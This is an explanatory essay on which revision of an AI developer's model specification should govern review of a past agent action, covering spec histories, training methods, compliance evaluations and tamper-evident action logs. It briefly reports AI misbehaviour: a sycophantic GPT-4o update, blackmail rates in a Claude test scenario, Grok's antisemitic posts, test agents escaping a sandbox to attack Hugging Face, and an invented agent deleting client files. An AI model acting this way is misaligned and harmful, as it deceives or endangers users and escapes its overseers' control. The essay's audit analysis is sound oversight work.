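# Which version of a revised AI model specification governs a past agent action

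## What are model specifications, and how often do they change?

A model specification, or spec, is a document that an AI developer publishes to describe how its model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow, what it should refuse, and how careful it should be before taking an irreversible action. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's Claude models. Both companies revise these documents and train their models to follow them.

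Revisions to a spec complicate the review of a model's past actions when the model works as an agent. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment system, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot's mistake is usually a bad answer that the reader can ignore, but an agent can make a wrong payment or empty a storage account, and somebody will have to judge that mistake afterwards, whether a court, a regulator, a company, an auditor or another AI agent. The developer's spec is an obvious standard to use. But the version in effect at the time of the review may differ from the one in effect at the time of the act, the model may have been trained on a third, and the verdict may depend on which version the reviewer applies. Few writers have addressed this problem directly, so an answer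 has to start from what specs are and how they change.

### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

Developers also publish usage policies, which are rules for what customers may do with the models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, while the usage policies describe how people should use ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which other firms build on OpenAI's models. Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products and makes them responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what the agents do through browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the policy part of a contract with individual users. Customers who break the policy risk a warning or the loss of access.

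It is therefore the customer who breaches a usage policy. Suppose a firm sets an agent to tidy its cloud storage and the agent deletes the wrong folder. The firm had a lawful purpose. Anthropic's policy has long lists of prohibitions on malware, weapons, fraud and surveillance, but no rule on how carefully an agent should treat files it has permission to handle. A reviewer can use the policy to decide whether the customer put the agent to a forbidden use, but needs the spec to judge the agent's own choice of action. In its spec, for example, OpenAI tells its models to keep irreversible actions to a minimum.

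The developers offer their specs as a basis for this kind of judgement. OpenAI writes that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's post introducing the current text, similarly says that publishing it lets readers see which of Claude's behaviours are "intended versus unintended". Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

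Neither company wrote its document as a code for assigning blame, and a reviewer has to allow for that. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present, so a given model's training may lag behind the text. The Spec also deliberately omits many internal policy distinctions. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for human readers and gave it ranked rules and defaults. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* with Claude as the primary reader, and they generally favour good judgement over strict rules, though they concede that clear rules make violations easier to identify. A reviewer using the constitution will therefore often have to weigh considerations rather than check an action against a rule, and two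 careful reviewers may weigh them differently even when they agree on the version.

### The revision record

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024. Six later versions followed up to August 2026:

| Version | Days since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | | First version |
| 12 February 2025 | 280 | Formal chain of command; public-domain licence |
| 11 April 2025 | 58 | No entry in OpenAI's release notes |
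| 12 September 2025 | 154 | Principles for agents; new top level of authority |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Wider mental-health guidance; authority of tool outputs |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Handling of false premises; removal of outdated guidance |

The last four dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, where the newest entry as of 22 August 2026 was dated 18 August. Over the whole period, the average interval between versions is 139 days, or about four and a half months, but three versions appeared within 97 days in the autumn of 2025. If an agent had acted on 11 September 2025 and its case had come up for review on 19 December, three newer versions would already have been published. The long gap in 2026 is less certain because the notes also have no entry for the April 2025 version, so the specification may have changed during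 the gap without an entry.

OpenAI says it usually revises its specification in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in the company's wider safety policies, and new capabilities or products. The first two include failures of the models themselves. It is therefore ordinary for a developer to write a new rule because something went wrong, and a reviewer who consults the current version may be reading text written in response to the incident under review.

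Claude's constitution has a much shorter public record. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2023) on 9 May of that year as a set of explicit principles for training. The present text replaced it on 21 January 2026, more than 32 months later. Anthropic had come to believe that a list of standalone principles was the wrong form, and that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave as it does in order to handle new situations.

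Work continued inside the company during those 32 months. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. The document was not part of the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation, but Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Two Anthropic employees who reposted Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* on a web forum noted that the January text contains almost all of that earlier document and is more than twice as long. So for some months at least, the text used to train a released model differed from the latest published version, and the public learned of it by accident.

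Anthropic expected to revise its constitution, which it wrote was "likely to change in important ways". On 29 November 2026, the opening of *Claude's Constitution* on the live web page differed from the January PDF only in having "all of our other guidance" where the PDF has "all our other guidance". This copy-edit does not establish that Anthropic has issued a new version, and the web text may have differed from the PDF from the first day. Comparing the openings also does not rule out a change of substance further down.

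Usage policies change at a steadier pace. Anthropic updates its policy about once a year, with versions taking effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. It announced the third version a month ahead in its *Usage policy update* (2025), and the fourth on 8 October, 35 days ahead, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

### Kinds of change

A reviewer most needs to know how the passage at issue changed, which a count of versions does not show. Some revisions add rules. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. An agent should stay within a scope of autonomy that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI compares this to a consultant working under a written scope of work. The agent should also control side effects by minimizing and disclosing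 irreversible actions, preferring reversible approaches and disturbing as little as possible. A reviewer who applied that text to an action from August 2025 would hold the agent to duties that OpenAI had not yet set out as principles for agents.

The same release changed the ranking of instructions. The Spec's "chain of command" assigns instructions levels of authority, and the higher-level instruction prevails when two conflict. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* summarises the February 2025 order as OpenAI's platform rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In September OpenAI renamed the Platform level Root and placed it above the System level, which had previously carried equal authority. The order became Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Such an edit can reverse the verdict on a past action even if it doesn't forbid or permit any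 particular act. If an agent followed a system-level instruction that conflicted with a top-level rule, it chose between instructions of equal authority under the earlier ranking but followed the wrong one under the later ranking.

Other revisions are presented as clarifications that change nothing. In October 2025, OpenAI published a revision that it said "clarifies" that a model may sometimes treat the output of a tool as having implicit authority, where this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A tool output is whatever comes back when the agent opens a file, runs a program or loads a web page. An agent might have opened a project's setup file in September and carried out the installation steps it found there. It had permission if the October text only states what the rule already meant, but not if that text created the permission. The word "clarifies" is some evidence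 that the permission already existed, but it isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI also wrote the rule.

Developers also delete guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models, which predate models that work through a problem at length before answering. The company had described an example of guidance that was no longer needed in March 2026. The Spec had advised earlier models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. Deleting such advice doesn't harm new models, but the older models it was written for may still be in use.

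A single release can clarify some rules, add others and loosen others, as Anthropic's 2026 usage-policy update did. Anthropic wrote that most of the update was meant to clarify existing rules. For example, it gathered its scattered restrictions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one new section, and pointed out that it had already prohibited the activity. It also added controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and that journalism has left the list of high-risk uses. A reviewer who relied on the summary "mostly clarification" would miss both the additions and the relaxations. To find them, the reviewer has to compare the new text with the old sentence by sentence.

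### What the developers preserve

Most past versions of the Model Spec are easy to get. Versions have their own dated web addresses; Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party catalogue page, links to the one for 27 October 2025. With the second release, OpenAI opened a public repository on GitHub, a site that stores files and their history, and said it would regularly publish new versions there. It also keeps a changelog. The repository begins with that second release, so it doesn't include the version of May 2024. At the same time, OpenAI stopped promising a blog post for every update and told readers to follow the Spec's website instead. The archive is more important as a result, because a person who waits for announcements may miss a version.

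OpenAI's notes date each update but don't state when the new text begins to apply, or to which models. That a version takes effect when it appears is therefore an assumption. It is a natural and convenient one, but OpenAI can set the text as much as three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

Anthropic preserves its usage policy more carefully than its constitution. Old versions of the policy, such as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), stay online with their effective dates and a banner marking them as replaced. The newest version links to its predecessor and has a PDF copy. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* also says the company will email customers when the policy changes, but the constitution is not among the documents these emails cover. Anthropic has promised to keep an up-to-date constitution on its website, but that promise does not cover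 old versions. The 2023 post remains online with a note pointing to its replacement, and the January 2026 PDF gives its publication date. The live page opens with neither a version date nor a list of changes.

Anthropic does keep full records for another document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It lists numbered versions, each with an effective date and a redline, a copy that marks every change. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. A reader can see in minutes what changed between any two versions. Keeping the same records for a constitution would be no harder, and they would be more useful to someone reviewing Claude's conduct.

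A policy's web page can show rules that are not yet in force. On 9 October 2026, the usual address of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) already displayed the text that would take effect on 12 November. During those five weeks, the rules in force were behind a link marked "Previous Version", so anyone who saved the main page as a record of them would have saved the wrong text. Policies can also change slightly between formal versions. ConductAtlas, an outside service that stores dated captures of such pages, logged a one-sentence cosmetic change to the same policy on 6 March 2026, about halfway between two effective dates. An effective date therefore does not always identify one exact text.

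Outsiders can help fill the gaps by copying and republishing old versions, because OpenAI has dedicated the Spec to the public domain since the second release, and Anthropic did the same with the January 2026 constitution.

### An invented case with three versions

In a simple invented case, a developer trains a model while version A of its spec is current. After training, the developer publishes version B, and a business deploys the model as an agent to reduce the business's storage bill. On 10 June, the agent deletes a client's stored files to cut costs. The business discovers the loss, the developer publishes version C in response, and the review takes place on 1 August.

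| Version | Published | Content on deletion | Role in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before training ended | Nothing | Trained version |
| B | 1 June | The agent should prefer reversible actions | Action-time version |
| C | 1 July | The agent must get confirmation before any deletion | Current version |

In the last column, the trained version is the one the model was trained to follow, whether or not the developer published it. The action-time version is the one published and in effect when the agent acted, and the current version is the one in effect at the time of the review. The order to reduce the storage bill is a runtime instruction, which is text the model receives while it works, and is not part of any of these versions.

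The agent broke no rule in version A. The business wanted lower costs, deletion lowers costs, and the spec had no rules about how to lower them. A reviewer may still think the agent acted foolishly, but would need a basis for that judgment other than a rule on deletion.

Under Version B, the reviewer would likely conclude that the agent chose badly, but would stop short of finding an outright breach. Deleting files is among the least reversible actions in office work, and if the agent could have moved them to cheaper storage, it should have. But Version B states only a preference, which other aims can outweigh. OpenAI's actual guidance on side effects similarly tells the model to weigh reversibility and proportion against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. The reviewer would have to ask what alternatives the agent had, what they would have required, and how clearly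 it could tell that the files mattered.

The case is easy to decide under version C, because the agent deleted files without confirmation and the rule has no exceptions. That rule was introduced three weeks after the deletion. All three reviews considered the same act of 10 June and the same evidence, and the verdict went from no breach to poor judgement to plain violation only because the text changed.

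Which verdict is correct depends partly on why the reviewer wants it, and a review can serve at least four purposes. The division into these purposes is analytical and does not come from the developers' documents.

One purpose is to decide whether the developer, the business that deployed the agent or, in a looser sense, the agent itself is at fault and deserves blame or a penalty. Fault normally depends on what the party could have known and done at the time, and nobody could have consulted version C on 10 June. Compensation may not depend on fault. A contract or a rule of liability may make the business pay for the client's lost files even if the agent fully complied with the spec then in effect.

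A review may also aim to repair the model. The developer then needs to know how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer now wants, so the current text is the natural standard, even though the model never trained on it. OpenAI already does something similar. In March 2026 it published a chart of how well successive models complied with the Spec, and acknowledged that a small part of the improvement reflects measuring older models against more recent policies. That exercise doesn't assign blame to the older models. OpenAI also writes that when training produces behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, it may adjust either the behaviour or the Spec. A review aimed at repair can therefore lead to a new version of the specification.

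The last purpose is to decide how far others should trust the agent. On 1 August, a second business might be considering the same agent for its own archives. It wants to know whether the agent will delete things without asking, not who was to blame or who is owed compensation. If the developer still serves the same model snapshot (the fixed copy that was running on 10 June), a finding that the agent broke no rule in version A doesn't give the business a reason to trust the agent with its files.

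## Which text was the model trained on and running under when it acted?

The agent's behaviour came from its training, which ended before the action, and from the instructions it received while it worked. The version in force on the day of the action shows only what the developer had published. Publishing a new rule does not change how a model snapshot already in service behaves until somebody retrains it, replaces it or gives it new instructions.

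### Why models depart from the published text

OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the Spec, which OpenAI sets as much as three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation in real use. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for reasons its trainers did not intend, then behave differently in a new situation.

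A reviewer who finds that a snapshot is older than a rule has not yet explained why the agent broke the rule, because a mismatch can also arise by accident, regardless of dates. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree with its users, although the Spec already opposed this. OpenAI attributed the failure to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training.

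OpenAI treats such a mismatch as a serious bug but can fix it by changing the Spec, which may make a past violation look like compliance. Suppose a spec requires an agent to ask before installing software, but the models often install common packages without asking, and users prefer that, so the developer relaxes the rule. An agent that installed a package without asking last month now appears to have complied, although it broke the rule in force at the time. A past action's agreement with the current version is therefore weak evidence of compliance until the reviewer has checked whether the passage changed after the action, and preferably why. The reason can be hard to find. OpenAI's entry for the August 2026 revision lists the changes but does not identify any of them as a response to behaviour the company had observed.

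### How a specification gets into a model

During training, the developer uses the spec to decide which outputs to encourage, then adjusts the numerical weights that determine the model's output to make those outputs more likely. When training ends, whatever the model has learned from the spec is in those weights, and the model does not normally look up the spec.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its safety specifications to its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI began with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It put the relevant passages of the specifications into the system prompt, the text a model receives ahead of a conversation, and collected the model's reasoning and answers. It then removed the passages from these records and trained the model on the rest, so that the model learned to reason from the rules without having them in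 its prompt. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, a separate model with access to the policies scored the answers, and training favoured high-scoring ones. In earlier methods, developers used a specification only to label some answers as better than others, and the model never trained on the text itself.

OpenAI published a sample of the resulting reasoning. In it, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method the police cannot trace. The model decodes the request, writes "Let's check the policy", and works through rules on illicit behaviour before refusing. It has no document to check, so it is reconstructing the policy from training. A similar passage in an agent's log is some evidence of which version the agent was trained on, though the agent may have misremembered the text. It is not evidence that the agent knew of any later version.

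Anthropic teaches its constitution by a different method, which it has used for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It trains the model on machine-written documents about the constitution, stories about AIs that behave well, and example conversations in which an earlier Claude has rewritten its answers to fit the relevant section. It then uses reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

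Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the text more accurately also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, which suggests that the training taught more than recitation. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. A record that a model was trained on version A therefore shows what the developer was aiming for, but not how much the model absorbed.

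The choice of text affects behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specs, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on the spec. A reviewer trying to explain an action therefore has reason to find out which version the model was trained on, even if its training was otherwise similar to another model's.

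The text a model was trained on and running under may be hard to establish, and it may not be a single document. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on a text it had not published. Anthropic also says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests and tool integrations. OpenAI's deliberative alignment used internal policies more detailed than the public Spec. The "trained version" of a snapshot can be several texts from different dates, including some that no outsider has read.

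Some researchers are working on models that read the rules while they work. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. The model learns to check and revise a draft against whatever principles it receives, and it writes down how it assessed the draft against each one. A developer could switch such an agent to a new version the same day by supplying the new text, and a reviewer would mainly need to know which text the agent received.

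The wording of a spec doesn't reveal which design a developer uses. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes everything after the overview as "direct instructions to the model". That phrase is no evidence that the model has the document in its context, because OpenAI tries to keep implementation details out of the text.

### Scoring old models on new rules

OpenAI's own measurements show how a change in the Spec's text can be mistaken for a change in the model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test of how well six OpenAI models follow the Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 focus areas, each an important clause of the Spec. In one prompt, a developer instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and the user asks for three to choose from. Under the short rubric given to the grader, only a single haiku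 complies.

The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking. It receives the Spec, the conversation, the answer and the rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes five scores for each answer and counts the answer as compliant if the median is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
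| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they have not weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday text requests and leave out agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully a model would handle a customer's files. The model that did the grading also received the highest score, and a different grader might not have ranked it first.

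All six models were tested against the current Spec, including rules that OpenAI wrote after it had trained the older ones. Guo and Wolfe accept that some of the increase comes from this mismatch, though OpenAI considers the effect small. In February 2025, OpenAI compared its models with its best system from May 2024 and similarly attributed most of the gain to better alignment. OpenAI may well be right, but it gives no figure for the effect in either announcement.

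To measure it, OpenAI would have to score each model on the old text as well as the new. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Scored on the old text | Scored on the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 78% | 72% |
| New model | 85% | 87% |

The new model leads the old one by 15 percentage points (87 − 72) on the new text and by 7 (85 − 78) on the old text. A developer that published only the right-hand column would report an improvement of 15 points, more than half of which disappears under the rules the old model was built to follow. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much closer the new model is to what the developer wants now, while the second measures how much better it is at what the developer wanted before.

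The old model's score drops six points when the text changes, although its answers stay the same. On a test of 596 prompts, that would be a net loss of about 36 compliant answers. If 50 answers went from compliant to non-compliant and 14 went the other way, the score would fall just as much, but 64 verdicts would have changed. A reviewer judging one action needs to know whether its verdict is among those that changed, so they cannot safely ignore the choice of version even if the average effect is small.

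The comparison has to use the same answers and the same grader for both versions of the text, with rubrics that match each version. Some prompts would have no counterpart. For example, OpenAI added its principles for users under 18 in December 2025, so a prompt that tests them has no verdict under the September text. It would be clearest to report the clauses found in both versions separately from those added or deleted. OpenAI has released the evaluation suite, and most past versions of the Spec are public, so outsiders could run the comparison for any model still in service.

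Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, supply part of the missing evidence. They extracted rules from the Model Spec of 18 December 2025 and tested models on them, using another model as the judge. A GPT-4o snapshot from sixteen months before that text violated the hard constraints in 41.5% of tests, compared with 31.7% for a GPT-5.5 snapshot from four months after it. This fits the idea that newer models follow newer rules better, but Rhodes and Singer also did not score the models on an older text.

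They also tested two Claude models, whose developer had no part in writing the Spec. These violated the same constraints in 22.0% and 23.2% of tests, less often than either OpenAI model. GPT-4o's score therefore cannot be explained simply by saying that a model has to train on OpenAI's rules to follow them.

The choice of judge can change the result as much as the version does. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models re-score a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's violation rate on its own developer's hard constraints went from 35.0% to 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other, though the ranking of the models barely changed. The 20-point range between judges is wider than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, so comparisons of an old text with a new one should use the same judge for both.

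A verdict can also depend on a single phrase. The Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used told models to respond to a dangerous situation with a disclaimer and generic advice. Their judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although explaining it was arguably the most useful thing to do. Editing that instruction could have made the same answers pass.

### Instructions given at run time

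An agent can also run on outdated instructions when its training is not at fault. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July introduced "a set of deprecated instructions", which the company had retired, and that these changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

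On this account, a reviewer who looked up the instructions that xAI regarded as current on 8 July would have read the wrong text, because Grok was following older instructions that the company thought it had withdrawn. xAI later published its new system prompt on GitHub, which helps reviewers assess what Grok did afterwards but does not establish which instructions it was following during those 16 hours.

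The explanation comes from the company responsible, and a bad prompt is less damaging to admit than a bad model. On 9 July, Musk had emphasized a different cause, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The two accounts could both be true, because an over-compliant model would also follow bad instructions readily, but in that case the prompt was only part of the cause. Running the same model snapshot with and without the retired instructions would test this, if somebody has kept both the snapshot and the instructions.

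### Models outside the document's scope

For some models, no published version clearly applies. Claude's constitution covers only mainline models. Askell and colleagues say they will keep evaluating how best to ensure that specialised models meet its core objectives, but they don't specify which provisions apply to those models. Guo and Wolfe describe the Model Spec as guiding behaviour "across ChatGPT and the API", and a model that OpenAI is still testing internally is in neither.

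That gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*,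 2026).

In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies" and of misleading the public about its precautions, but does not mention the Model Spec. The state is challenging the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, and it can do so without showing that any agent broke a rule of the Spec.

A reviewer who wanted to judge the agents' own conduct would struggle to find a standard. The public Spec may not have applied to them, and if OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models, the text that guided their earlier training would not describe what they were meant to do in the test. Internal policies are the nearest substitute, but companies revise those too, and outsiders cannot look up the old versions. The Attorney General says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a small amount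 of public material and some redacted messages. An outside reviewer might therefore have to win a dispute over disclosure before asking which version applied.

### Should the trained version govern?

None of these works addresses whether to judge a past action by the version the model was trained on. The arguments on each side are inferences from how training works.

One argument for applying the version the model was trained on and running under is that an agent should be judged by what it could have done. In the invented case of the deleted files, the model had finished training before the developer published version B on 1 June. Calling the 10 June deletion a breach of version B would fault the agent for ignoring a text it had never been given. Knowing which version the model was trained on also helps the developer diagnose the failure. If the model was trained on a rule and broke it,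 the training did not work. If it was never trained on the rule, the developer may only need to bring the model up to date.

The argument from inability is weaker than it looks, though, because many rules in a spec restate ordinary prudence, which a model can pick up from the rest of its training. The Claude models in Rhodes and Singer's tests followed OpenAI's hard constraints better than OpenAI's own models did. Version A contained nothing about deletion, but the model may still have been able to recognise that destroying a client's files was risky. Inability is a better excuse when nobody could guess the rule, as with a new ranking of whose instructions take priority.

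It can also be hard to prove which text the model was trained on, because often only the developer knows. If the developer is the party under review, it has a motive to name the most lenient version. Even an honest developer might be unable to name a single version if training had several stages that used different documents.

People outside the company can rely only on what it publishes. A client deciding whether to give an agent access to its archives can read version B but cannot find out that the model was trained on version A. OpenAI could fairly answer that it openly publishes a Spec that is ahead of its models, so nobody should assume full compliance. But that warning does not identify which rules a particular model has yet to learn, so customers cannot plan for them.

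A standard based on training would also give developers a reason to delay retraining, since they could rely on the older and perhaps looser text for longer. The developer or the business could have closed the gap without retraining by adding version B's preference for reversible actions to the agent's runtime instructions, and they had nine days to do so before the files were lost. The agent's training may be a reason not to blame the agent, but either company could still have read version B and acted on it.

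## How can a log prove which version was in force?

Before applying version B to the deletion of 10 June, a reviewer has to establish that version B was in force that day. By the review on 1 August, the developer has published version C, and the developer and the business may want different versions to apply. Their own logs are weak evidence because each company can edit its own files. Version binding means recording with an action the exact text that applied, so that someone who trusts neither company can check it later. The techniques come from computer security, where engineers have long used them for software releases and website certificates, and applying them to model specifications is an adaptation.

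### Building the record

The logging software first computes a digest of the specification, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. The digest of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same digest, so a reviewer can treat files with matching digests as identical.

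Changing a single character changes the digest, so the developer has to settle which file counts. The same words saved as a web page and as a PDF have different digests, and so do the two copies of Claude's constitution whose openings differ by the word "of". A specification may also consist of several files. For that case, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies computing a digest of each file, listing the digests beside the file names in a fixed order, and computing a digest of the list. Joining the files first would be ambiguous, because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same characters as "a" followed by "bc".

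Farley's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Several people have submitted drafts on logging AI agents' actions. The drafts cited below are all individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

The software next writes the digest into the record of the action, along with the name of the model snapshot and a digest of the runtime instructions. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) has the component that enforces limits on the agent write this record, so the agent doesn't write its own. That component signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record.

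Each record also contains a digest of the one before it. If somebody alters record 4126, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 4127, and the reviewer can see where the chain breaks. Sahu points out two gaps. Somebody can remove the latest records, which leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, and whoever holds the private key can rewrite the history from any point and sign it again. In the deletion case the business holds the key, so the chain alone doesn't protect the reviewer against the business.

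An outside party can close most of this gap. Each midnight the business sends the digest of its latest record to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token. The service never receives the log itself. From then on, a change to any earlier record would produce a final digest that doesn't match the token. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a working system that combines signatures, outside timestamps and an append-only log for agent runs. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering tried on it. The developer also has to timestamp each version of the specification on the day of publication, because otherwise the log would refer to an undated text.

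A token shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the business could have written it earlier. Copying the previous midnight's token into the first record of the new day shows that the record was written after that token was issued, because nobody could have known the token in advance. Without tokens, the times in a log come only from the operator's own clock. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) forbids backdated times, but the draft's check only confirms that no record has an earlier time than the one before it. A business that wrote its whole June log on 2 July, with plausible times in ascending order, would pass this check.

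### Checking the record of 10 June

The record of the deletion might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4127 |
| Time | 10 June, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Action and outcome | Delete folder "client-archive"; succeeded |
| Model snapshot | storage-agent-0415 |
| Specification | Version B, digest 9c41…e07a |
| Runtime instructions | Digest 51d8…20bf |
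| Previous record | Digest e6b3…7f19 |
| Signature | By the business's logging software |

The reviewer first checks the signature, using a copy of the logging software's public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could have put their own key there. The reviewer then computes the digest of record 4126, compares it with e6b3…7f19, and follows the chain forward to the last record of the day, whose digest is in the midnight token. If everything matches, record 4127 existed in its present form by midnight on 10 June, three weeks before the developer published version C.

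To identify the specification, the reviewer downloads version B from the developer's archive and computes its digest, 9c41…e07a. The developer has a token from 1 June for the same digest. The text therefore existed before the deletion, and the business was referring to it when it logged "Version B".

A log that records version B's digest doesn't prove that version B was in force. For example, software that logged a digest of Anthropic's main usage-policy page on 9 October 2026 would have accurately recorded a policy that had not yet taken effect. The developer should therefore also sign a release notice for each version, with the digest, the effective date and the models it covers.

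The reviewer also has to rule out a version that the developer published between 1 and 10 June, and a token for version B can't show whether there was one. If the developer chains its release notices as the business chains its records, and an outside party timestamps the latest notice every day, the token of 10 June will show whether version B's notice was still the latest.

For the runtime instructions, the reviewer asks the business for the text and compares its digest with 51d8…20bf. Nobody can turn a digest back into the text, so the business has to keep the file. It can keep its instructions confidential until a review, but it can't then hand over a more careful set than the agent received. xAI could have used such a field to show which system prompt Grok was following during the 16 hours in July 2025. A very short instruction needs extra protection, since an outsider could compute the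 digests of likely wordings until one matched. To prevent this, Farley's draft mixes at least 16 random bytes into each value that an operator wants to conceal, then computes the digest.

The model snapshot is the weakest entry because it is a name the developer chose, and the business can't compute a digest of weights it never receives. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven that host models for others. Providers can change how a deployed system behaves through further training, new filters, an edited system prompt or different routing, without announcing it or changing the version number. None of the providers published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the documented one. The entry in record 4127 is therefore good evidence of which model the business requested,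 but weaker evidence that the same model produced the response.

### Why a version name is weaker than a digest

Someone has to maintain a version name, and the text can change while the name stays the same. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) mentions a software operation in which every digest in the release records was correct, but the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Policies can have the same problem. After the cosmetic edit to Anthropic's usage policy in March 2026, two slightly different texts had the same effective date.

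Sometimes a log's version field gives the version of the file format, not of the rule. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, report that auditors required IBM Research to version its policies when they certified how it develops its Granite models. The paper presents a file format with a "policy_version" field, but defines that field as the version of the format. Two different policies could therefore both have "v1.0" there. Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its agent-governance software, lists the standard fields of a chained audit entry. They include the ID of the rule that matched but no version or digest of it, so if an employee later edits the rule and keeps its ID, the entry won't show which wording applied.

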